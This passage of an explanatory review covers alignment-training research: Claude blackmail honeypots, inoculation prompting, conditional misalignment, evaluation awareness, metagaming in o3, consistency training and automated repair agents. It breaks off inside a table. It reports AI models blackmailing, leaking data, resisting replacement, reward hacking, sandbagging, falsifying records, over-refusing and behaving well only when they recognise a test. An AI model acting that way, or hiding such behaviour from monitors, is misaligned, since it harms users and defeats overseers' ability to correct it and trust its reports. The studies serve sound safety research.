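Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning because it let the researchers try new datasets quickly. Released models also go through extensive reinforcement learning, which might undo the benefits. To check this, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic training, and the other three had also learned from constitution documents, two of them with additional high-quality chat data. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that were better aligned at the start were still better aligned afterward, on both the honeypots and a lightweight version of the audit.

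This reinforcement learning used tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

They also tested a simple change to reinforcement learning. In the original tasks, a user usually made a harmful request in an ordinary chat. The researchers left the user's message unchanged but added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model could call, though the tools were of no use for the request. Mixing in these modified tasks made misbehaviour on the honeypots fall faster during training.

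The paper's introduction says the change "substantially reduced" agentic misalignment, but the detailed results describe a "small but significant" improvement in how quickly the model got better. The experiment also varied the tools and system prompts together, so it does not show how much the tools contributed, but it supports the explanation that Claude 4's safety training had a gap. The model could already respond appropriately to a harmful request in a plain chat, and some exposure to features of agent work, such as tools, helped it behave better as an agent.

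### The released models

Anthropic used the imitation scenarios to train only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. From Opus 4.5 onwards, it used the methods based on advice, documents and more varied reinforcement learning. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. A preliminary audit described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 found a lower rate of misaligned behaviour in that model than in any other recent leading model.

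This matches the experiments but is weaker evidence. Opus 4.5 is a later model from a different product line, and Anthropic changed much else in its training, including the rewards. Any of these changes could have improved its behaviour.

*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, offers a somewhat closer comparison. It contains 35 new scenarios in which an agent discovers both a threat to itself and a harmful way to respond to it. The scenarios avoid the urgent tone of the original blackmail test, and the researchers ran each one 25 times per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 7.0% of runs. Its successor, Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had not trained on the imitation scenarios, misbehaved in 0.2%.

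The new scenarios closely resemble the old ones, so Sonnet 4.5's rate of 7.0% suggests that its near-perfect results did not fully carry over even to similar situations. Sonnet 4.5 still did better than seven of the other nine models. OpenAI's rate also fell from 12.5% to 4.2% between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so newer models may be improving for many reasons. Measuring the effect of the imitation scenarios would require a copy of Sonnet 4.5 trained without them.

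The results for Haiku 4.5 are also hard to interpret because the model could often tell that it was being tested. Anthropic's shorter account of the research says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5, the first of these models, had trained on similar scenarios. When Anthropic released it, the company declined to publish the full results of its honeypot tests. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, according to a passage of the system card that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Anthropic assumed that the model also often recognised the tests without saying so, and did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real emergency.

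Kutasov and colleagues deliberately experimented on models that had finished learning from internet text before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Newer models may have read about the scenario, and their perfect scores cover only a few situations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found different failures in simulations after the blackmail results had improved.

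### From simple chats to agents in other models

All the training experiments so far took place inside one company, so it matters whether other models respond the same way. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) worked with Anthropic on *Model Spec Midtraining* but used openly available models. A model spec is a document, such as Claude's constitution, that describes how a model should behave. Li and colleagues first trained models on synthetic documents discussing a spec, then on example conversations that followed it.

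Their simplest experiment trained two copies of a model on the same cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy had previously read documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other had read documents that attributed them to pro-American values. The first copy then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The cheese examples fitted both motives, and the documents determined which one each copy adopted.

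Li and colleagues then tested transfer from simple chats to agent work. Each example conversation was one question and one answer. In the test, the model worked as an email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and had a chance to leak company data or endanger an employee.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, misbehaviour | Qwen3-32B, misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
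| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Documents followed by conversations closed 93% and 87% of the headroom, compared with 29% and 74% for the conversations with reasoning. On Qwen3-32B, the difference disappeared when Li and colleagues used many more conversations, because both methods then brought misbehaviour close to zero. The documents may therefore mainly reduce the number of examples needed, although a harder test could still show a difference between the methods.

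The spec was also well matched to the test. It discussed how fear of termination can distort judgement and encouraged the model to accept its own impermanence, and in the test the model faced the threat of replacement. The experiment shows that lessons about self-preservation can transfer from conversation to action, but a developer would have to know self-preservation was a problem before writing such a spec.

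Li and colleagues also compared two versions of a spec with the same five rules. One added explanations of the values behind the rules, and the other added detailed sub-rules. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but the explanations were better at preventing models from misusing a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, such reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with sub-rules.

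*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a less consistent benefit from explaining values. It describes versions of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, trained with reinforcement learning on different forms of a constitution. The table shows how often each version took harmful actions as an agent, and how often it gave subtly misaligned answers on a test for bad behaviour that spreads beyond the narrow training that caused it.

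| Version | Harmful actions as an agent | Subtly misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Rules grounded in values | 3.7% | 40.5% |
| Bare rules | 6.5% | 32.5% |
| Assigned rules | 9.6% | 15.0% |

Of the three trained versions, the one with rules grounded in values did best on the agent test and worst on the second test. Its rate of harmful actions was not clearly different from the original model's. No version showed egregious misalignment on the second test, but a developer who relied only on the agent test would have chosen the version that gave subtly misaligned answers most often.

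Google DeepMind has also tried the advice method. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on conversations in which it gave difficult advice, based on a list of desirable traits. The model showed mild to significant improvements on four tests that differed from this training. The tests included an agent test similar to Anthropic's, one of whether the model breaks constraints under pressure to perform, and one in which a simulated patient tries to get an AI therapist to endorse delusions. Training on documents helped on most of the tests but not all.

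Endorsing a delusion is quite different from leaking company secrets, so the results suggest that the advice method can address several kinds of failure at once. However, the last of the four tests, an adaptive audit over several turns, was not a strict check, because the researchers had used it to improve their method.

The team also found side effects that a safety score might not show. Examples meant to teach the model when to ask for clarification made it ask all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Training data without any tool calls sometimes made the model worse at using tools. On a test of harmful actions, a model that can no longer use its tools can appear to be refusing. The team reduced these problems by mixing in ordinary training data and searching the synthetic conversations for patterns that appeared too often.

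### When later training contradicts the principles

In these successful cases, the later training agreed with the documents or at least didn't contradict them. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied a model whose later training rewarded it for cheating on coding problems. Learning to cheat can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable can prevent this spread, so Jose and Stastny tried to teach the same idea beforehand with about 56,000 synthetic documents.

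The model learned to express the idea and defended it in debate. But after the reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. Giving the instruction during training still worked. Jose and Stastny found that documents could link cheating with new ethical views, and suggest that creating a new association is easier than overriding an old one.

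The documents in this experiment defended cheating, so it did not directly test teaching good principles. The distinction between new and old associations may still matter for Anthropic's approach, because its stories compete with many existing stories about dangerous AI. Anthropic's training on documents and stories reduced blackmail considerably, but the rate afterward was still 19%.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined a conflict between documents and examples more directly. Its models choose ships for trading voyages, either by following a charter of seven rules or by maximising profit. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about the charter. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later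 conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

Replacing 164 of those examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced this to 13%. The replacements covered the exact task being tested, so some effect is unsurprising. But real training also contains occasional examples that reward the wrong thing, and developers can't remove the ones they haven't noticed.

Baines and colleagues also tested two of the seven rules that the charter documents covered but the later training examples did not demonstrate. GLM-4.5-Air obeyed these two rules 19% of the time without the documents and 53% with them. A smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers also removed demonstrations of the two rules from the documents, leaving only descriptions. The documents therefore improved obedience to rules that the later training omitted,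 but it remained far from reliable.

The type of later training also mattered. In another Gemma model, training on the documents increased charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning in which the model answered without reasoning first. Anthropic's models kept their advantage through reinforcement learning, but on tasks that rewarded harmlessness, whereas the reward in the trading tasks was compatible with either motive. Baines and colleagues caution that their training may not match what leading companies do.

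The 164 examples that favoured profit had little effect on what GLM-4.5-Air said about its rules. In ordinary chats, the model that followed the charter 90% of the time endorsed it about as often as the one that followed it 13% of the time.

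## Experiments that test safety training outside the setting it used

A developer who tested those two versions of GLM-4.5-Air only in ordinary chats would have rated them about equally. Several research groups have designed experiments to study this danger. They deliberately give a model a fault, or find one that training has produced, and apply a standard repair. Once the repaired model passes the usual test, they test it again in a setting that the repair did not cover. They also run the new test on a model that never had the fault, because some prompts lead any model to give bad answers.

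### Chat training and agent tasks

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) studied models that had learned to reward hack, or earn reward by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it. As in Jose and Stastny's experiments, the misbehaviour spread to unrelated situations, a pattern researchers call emergent misalignment.

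MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to repair the models with reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent. This supports Kutasov and colleagues' explanation that Claude 4 resorted to blackmail because its safety training in chat had left a gap in agent work. It is also more direct evidence, because MacDiarmid and colleagues measured the misalignment before and after the repair.

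A different repair, called inoculation prompting, worked more broadly. Researchers tell the model during training that the cheating is acceptable, as Jose and Stastny also did, and leave this instruction out afterwards. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn from internet text to associate cheating with bad character in general, and that permission to cheat breaks the association. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude.

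When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead rewrote finished training episodes to include the permission and trained a model to imitate them, the model was still misaligned, especially on agent tasks.

### Faults that return with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether three repairs had left faults behind. Most of their experiments start from a dataset in which an assistant writes insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. Training on this data alone makes GPT-4o give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Their standard test consists of eight such questions, and a second uses the same questions with a cue that resembles the training data, such as an instruction to write the answer inside a Python template.

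| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with 80% ordinary chat | Code template | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code mixed with 10% ordinary chat | Code template | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | Code template | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had requested for teaching | Mention of a class | Near zero | 7.1% |

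Even a model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat passed the standard test. The cue alone did not cause the bad answers, since the original GPT-4o gave none with the code template and GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost none with the classroom wording.

Dubiński and colleagues present all these results as examples of "conditional misalignment", but the results differ greatly. Mixing ordinary chat data with the insecure code did little to reduce the conditional fault, whereas training on the same kind of data afterwards nearly eliminated it. A rate of 0.41% is about one answer in 240. The teaching result also depends on the model, since GPT-4o trained on the same data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the classroom wording.

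A conditional fault matters more to users the more often they supply the cue. Suppose that 10% of questions come with a code template. Dubiński and colleagues report that GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gives misaligned answers 20% of the time without a coding context and 65% of the time with one, so its overall rate would be 24.5%. If the model trained on the 20% mixture fails 0.4% of the time without the cue and 22.3% with it, its overall rate would be 2.6%. The standard test, which has no code templates, would show a 98% improvement when the true figure is 89%. The mixture would still be much safer than the insecure code alone, but 86% of the remaining failures would occur on questions with code templates.

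A cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on examples of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user was on a road trip.

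A tester who doesn't know about the poisonous recipes is unlikely to ask about fishing trips. Dubiński and colleagues suggest broadening the standard tests as much as possible, or using software that searches for odd behaviour based on the structure of the training data. An outside auditor who can see the training data, as Apollo Research can under its agreement with OpenAI, is more likely to guess the right cue than one who sees only the finished model.

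### Inoculation prompts as cues

Inoculation prompting seems especially likely to leave a conditional fault, because the model learns the bad behaviour under one particular instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. When they tested the model without a system prompt, emergent misalignment was much lower. It returned under several harmless prompts, including one that told the model to be truth-seeking. These prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on a version trained on secure code.

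In another experiment, the training data led GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question specified a certain answer format. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler in 31% of answers in that format. When training included an inoculation prompt about adopting unexpected characters, seven of the ten trained models did so in at most 1% of answers when there was no system prompt. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Telling the model *never* to adopt an unexpected character also brought the persona back in many cases, perhaps because the wording was similar. A different inoculation prompt worked better, with the persona returning only under prompts very close to the one used in training.

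These results do not contradict Anthropic's reduction of 75–90%, which came from tests without the inoculation prompt. Anthropic's setting was also more favourable, partly because its models learned from their own attempts at a task, while most of Dubiński and colleagues' models imitated text from elsewhere. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to answer trivia questions wrongly. When the inoculation prompt was restored, it gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 11.6% of the time if it had learned from its own inoculated answers, and 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's answers.

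Anthropic's models also wrote out their reasoning during training. In a similar trivia experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, an openly available model, including the reasoning in the training data reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. The reasoning may account for only part of that drop, because training on the same answers without it also reduced the rate, to 6.3%. Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning, so the size of any conditional fault in a model trained like Anthropic's is still unknown.

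### When the cue is the test itself

A model can also respond to signs that somebody is testing it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two possible reasons. Training may have fitted the model too closely to the quirks of its tests, or the model may behave well under evaluation to pursue different aims elsewhere. The paper argues that test results cannot separate these explanations, because the model behaves the same way during tests in both cases.

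Either would make a better score ambiguous. Let *a* be the share of test runs that the model recognises as tests, *p* its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and *q* its rate in the others. The test then reports

ap + (1 − a)q

In ordinary use, the model seldom thinks it is being tested, so users see a rate close to *q*. In this invented example, two quite different changes produce the same test result.

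| | Runs recognised as tests | Misbehaviour when recognised | Misbehaviour when not recognised | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0% | 20% | 18% |
| After training, better behaviour | 10% | 0% | 2.2% | 2% |
| After training, better recognition | 90% | 0% | 20% | 2% |

Both repairs seem to remove 89% of the misbehaviour, but the one in the last row does not help users. Researchers could discover this by looking separately at the runs that the model did not recognise as tests, if they could identify those runs. They usually check whether the model mentions the test in its reasoning or its answer, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The runs it recognises may also use cruder scenarios, which could produce more or less misbehaviour for other reasons.

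Researchers therefore try to change whether models recognise a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers, then repeated the measurement after telling them that the prompt was part of an evaluation. In almost all the models, stated awareness of being tested rose and the bias fell considerably. This shows that models can behave better when they know about a test. But the models were also told that the test concerned their behaviour, which may have prompted them to be careful. A model that works out for itself that a scenario looks artificial might react less strongly.

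Anthropic tried to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested. The model was one of two it had trained on scenarios resembling its honeypots. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tested the model before release, could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained its low rates of deception. Anthropic found internal patterns of activity that appeared when the model read a staged blackmail scenario and seemed to represent that the scenario was artificial. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that suppressing these patterns made the model mention tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehave more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

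Awareness therefore seems to account for some of Sonnet 4.5's good results but not all of its improvement. This conclusion assumes that the intervention removed most of the recognition, and a drop in the model's mentions of it is imperfect evidence of that.

### Recognition that models do not mention

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the internal activity of six openly available models with what the models wrote. The researchers derived a direction in each model's activity from 16 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt mentioning a real user and one mentioning an AI evaluator. In at least one layer of every model, this direction ranked a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random message from a real user more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

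On questions from a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness of being tested. How test-like a question was in a model's internal representations barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. In four of the six models, the correlation was no higher than for a random direction.

The weak correlation may have a less worrying cause. All the questions in that comparison came from one benchmark, and very few responses mentioned a test, so there was little variation to explain. The direction that separates benchmark questions from users' messages may also partly reflect their different styles rather than any recognition of a test. But the direction is related to what models say about tests, because pushing a model's activity towards the test-like side increased mentions of tests in at least three of the four models tried.

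Counting remarks in a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to rule out awareness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also measures what it calls *prompted* awareness by asking models directly whether material comes from a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that this measures whether a model can tell tests from ordinary use, while unprompted remarks show whether it raises the possibility of a test on its own. In tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, UK AISI found no sabotage by any model, but the models could still reliably distinguish alignment tests from ordinary use when asked. The absence of sabotage is reassuring, but less so than if the models had been unable to tell the difference.

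Part of the problem may come from the tests and be easier to fix. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in scenarios like the blackmail test, models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions that asked models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated this awareness, even in capable models.

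### Awareness during OpenAI's training

Apollo Research and OpenAI's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports on training meant to reduce scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's. The training reduced covert misbehaviour on held-out tests, but the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 occasionally remarked that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, and the researchers found that such remarks affected how often it misbehaved. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

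In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a follow-up on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) investigated where the model's recognition of being tested came from. They examined o3 during reinforcement learning that was aimed at its skills and included no alignment tasks, before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment-test runs in which o3 mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. A developer who finds more awareness of testing after safety training should therefore check how much the model showed beforehand.

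Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor the model's behaviour. Metagaming increased too, but misbehaviour did not fall overall. In some cases the model considered the grading at length and then took the bad action, perhaps because it guessed wrongly about which behaviour would earn a reward. Awareness of grading can therefore leave a score unchanged or even make it worse.

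The later training had similarly mixed effects on three tests. In the coding test, a model is under pressure to claim it has completed an impossible task. In the deliberate underperformance test, it learns that a high score would lead to restrictions on it. In the third test, it has an incentive to falsify records.

| Test | Metagaming before later training | Metagaming in released o3 | Misbehaviour before later training | Misbehaviour in released o3 |
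|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsified records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether the model in the last row learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop mentioning the grading. Closing 99% of the headroom with very little talk of grading would normally count as an excellent result, but training a model against a monitor can teach it to conceal bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

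During reinforcement learning, the model increasingly used terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever it imagined was grading it, and the researchers noticed this only after extensive manual review. A developer who counted only remarks about tests would have missed part of the increase.

Metagaming also occurs outside tests. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of recent ChatGPT traffic. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that the usual cycle of measuring and fixing failures could make it more common. If a model misbehaves only when it believes nobody is watching, developers are less likely to catch its failures and turn them into tests, so the cycle may select for such models.

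### A repair that can strengthen another fault

Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way whatever irrelevant cues a prompt contains, which might seem to avoid many of these problems. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, started with requests that a model already handled well. They added a jailbreak or a user's mistaken opinion to each one and trained the model to respond as it had without the addition. In one version they trained it to reproduce its earlier answer, and in the other its earlier internal activity while reading the prompt.

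Training on answers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one set of harmful requests held out from training. Some of the jailbreaks were also new, so the improvement carried over to other tests of the same failure mode. The two versions of the training reduced sycophancy about equally well.

The model trained on answers over-refused more, responding to 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 88.3% for the model trained on internal activity. But it let through 5.7% of jailbreaks across two tests, compared with 38.1% for the other model. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would reduce over-refusal. They also warn that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe if its original answers were bad, and they removed such answers from their data.

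Africa and Mani (2026) investigated that danger in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They deliberately gave each model one of four faults, then applied seven forms of consistency training. The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for the two forms that Irpan and colleagues used. A negative number is an improvement.

| Fault | Training on internal activity | Training on answers |
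|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on misleading patterns | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The sycophantic models tended to confirm users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Only 25% of all the training runs on these models reduced the sycophancy, while 72% of the runs on models with emergent misalignment reduced the misalignment. Africa and Mani suggest that pressure to be consistent breaks up reward hacking, which takes many different forms, but reinforces agreeing with the user, which is a single stable habit.

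Training a model on its majority answers can make a common habit more common. In a hypothetical case where a model flatters users in 60% of its answers, and a developer trains it on the majority view among three answers, 65% of the training examples will be flattering. If the model starts at 30%, only 22% will be. The mechanism is not always this simple. In Africa and Mani's experiments, training models on single answers, without choosing among several, reduced reward hacking about as well as some of the consistency methods but did not increase sycophancy. They therefore attribute the increase in sycophancy to the selection step.

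Consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in Llama models that had been trained only to predict text, but barely changed it in versions that had already been through post-training. Developers can therefore avoid much of the increase by reducing sycophancy first. The difference between these models also explains why Irpan and colleagues saw sycophancy fall, since their models usually gave sound answers when users expressed no opinion.

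Each of Africa and Mani's models had only one planted fault, so the table does not show that sycophancy rises in the same model whose reward hacking falls. Their separate measurements of harmful compliance come closer to showing one fault worsen as another improves. Before consistency training, the models almost never helped with harmful requests on StrongREJECT, a standard test of such behaviour, averaging 0.003. Afterwards they averaged 0.113, and the score had risen in 489 of 494 runs. Other kinds of further training might also have weakened the models' refusals, but a developer who checked only the planted fault would often have seen it improve and missed the rise in harmful compliance.

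## Experiments with AI agents that raise safety scores

Africa and Mani noticed the rise in harmful compliance only because they ran an extra test. Checking every repair on many tests, and trying another repair whenever one failed, would take a developer a lot of staff time. AI agents can now do much of this work. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, described agents that searched for repairs to ten failures. Chen and colleagues also published the study under a title that limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

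### How the agents work

Each failure had its own run. Four agents first surveyed the published methods for repairing it. Five others, built on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted its code to a monitoring model. The monitor rejected methods that used benchmark questions or copied a stronger model's answers. Training the small model with an approved method took about 30 minutes on one GPU. The trained model's score then appeared on a leaderboard that all five agents could read, and the cycle began again. A run lasted up to 48 hours, and nine of the ten runs tried more than 150 methods.

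For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked the small model with the most room to improve, so the gains come from models that were unusually prone to that failure.

The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks per failure. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, disguised harmful requests with a string of odd characters, a role-play or a rewording. The overall score was the geometric mean of the headroom closed on each benchmark. With three benchmarks that close shares *a*, *b* and *c*, the score is

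(*a* × *b* × *c*)^(1/3)

and it drops to zero if any benchmark ends at or below its starting level.

Suppose a method closes 90% of the headroom on two benchmarks but only 1% on a third. The ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is 20%. Raising the third benchmark from 1% to 2% lifts the geometric mean to 25%, while raising one of the others from 90% to 100% lifts it to only 21%. An agent therefore gains most by working on its weakest benchmark.

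The choice of training technique made a large difference for sycophancy. In some extra runs, Chen and colleagues allowed the agents to use only supervised fine-tuning. The best methods closed 37–41% of the headroom on a benchmark that tests whether a model changes its feedback to please the user, but only 1–1.5% on one in which people describe their own questionable conduct. Agents that could use any technique closed 68% and 33%. The restricted methods would have looked more than half as good as the unrestricted one on the feedback benchmark alone, but their overall scores were 4.5% and 6%, compared with 26%.

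### Results on tests the agents never saw

Each failure also had a held-out benchmark. The table shows how much of the possible improvement the best method achieved on the target benchmarks, and how the results differed on the held-out benchmarks.

| Failure | Headroom closed | What was new in the held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices between reward and ethics in text adventures |
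| Deception (stating known falsehoods under pressure) | 82% | Different incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | Work as an agent with tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | A new family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 60% | New occupations, in a story with two people |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Another regulation, from one of the target benchmarks |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from one of the target benchmarks |
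| Hallucination (claims a source does not support) | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False premises, with repeated pushback |

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the methods had no effect beyond their own benchmarks, each would have had a roughly even chance of beating the untrained model, and the chance of all ten succeeding would have been about 1 in 1,000. However, some of the tests required broader generalisation than others. A model that seeks less power in unseen games from the same collection has generalised less far than one that resists hidden instructions while using tools for the first time.

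Chen and colleagues then tested one of the leading methods for each failure in Petri audits of one, three and five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented the scenarios and rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. The repaired models did better on almost every failure at every length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, although the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

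This is good evidence that a repair can carry over to other tests of the same failure. The ten main runs provide no evidence about other failures, because nobody checked, for example, whether the repair for deception made a model more sycophantic. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The agents' methods also beat ideas from experienced safety researchers. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents surpassed the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues see the result as a reason to have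 people choose the benchmarks and agents search for methods, which makes the choice of benchmarks even more important.

### One benchmark instead of several

To find out whether several benchmarks were necessary, Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents only one prompt injection benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. They then ran the winning method on the other prompt injection tests. Two of these use attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to trick one another's models. InjecAgent is the held-out test with tools.

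| Benchmark | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (target) | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extracting secrets | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, taking control | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | 69.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the two Tensor Trust results that the method had learned only superficial features of one benchmark. But the repair carried over almost completely to InjecAgent, a result they show in a chart and do not discuss. This may be because InjecAgent, like the original benchmark, hides instructions in material the model is processing, while Tensor Trust players write their attacks directly to the model. A developer whose only held-out test was InjecAgent would have thought the repair was general.

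A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave each of three eight-agent teams a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the headroom on its team's benchmark. When Chen and colleagues scored each team's winner on three measures it had not been trained for, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. One measure was the share of harmless requests the model answered, so the average mixes resistance to jailbreaks with helpfulness. Even so, for each winner, only one measure improved and the other two fell.

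A hypothetical example shows why more benchmarks can help. A narrow trick closes 70% of the headroom on one benchmark and none on any other, while a general repair closes 30% on all of them. On the first benchmark alone, the trick scores 70 and the repair scores 30. With an ordinary average over two benchmarks, the trick still leads 35 to 30, and it falls behind only with three or more. With a geometric mean, the trick scores zero as soon as a second benchmark is added. But if the trick works equally well on every added benchmark, it still scores 70 with either method.

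The variety of benchmarks is therefore at least as important as their number. Chen and colleagues recommend using as many benchmarks as possible because it is hard to predict which ones will produce a general repair. But their experiments compare one benchmark with a varied set of three to five, so they cannot separate the effect of adding more tests from the effect of adding different kinds of tests. The InjecAgent result suggests that a second benchmark too similar to the first would have added little.

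### Narrow success in an earlier study

Anthropic had met a similar problem a few months earlier. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. This imitates a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

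Two researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000, but they had developed their methods on a single dataset of people's preferences between chat answers. On other subjects, the best method scored 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding, and the coding score was still about twice the human result. Another leading method scored 0.75 in maths but made coding worse. It relied on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

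Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise. They tried only one method and suspect they adapted it badly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the work, acknowledges that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given. It recommends letting agents test their ideas on several datasets while they search. The August study did something similar, but its task was too different for a direct comparison.

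### When a higher score stops helping

Chen and colleagues also checked whether methods higher on the leaderboard did better in the Petri audit. For deception and prompt injection, they audited four methods from different points on the leaderboard, running 100 conversations with each. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
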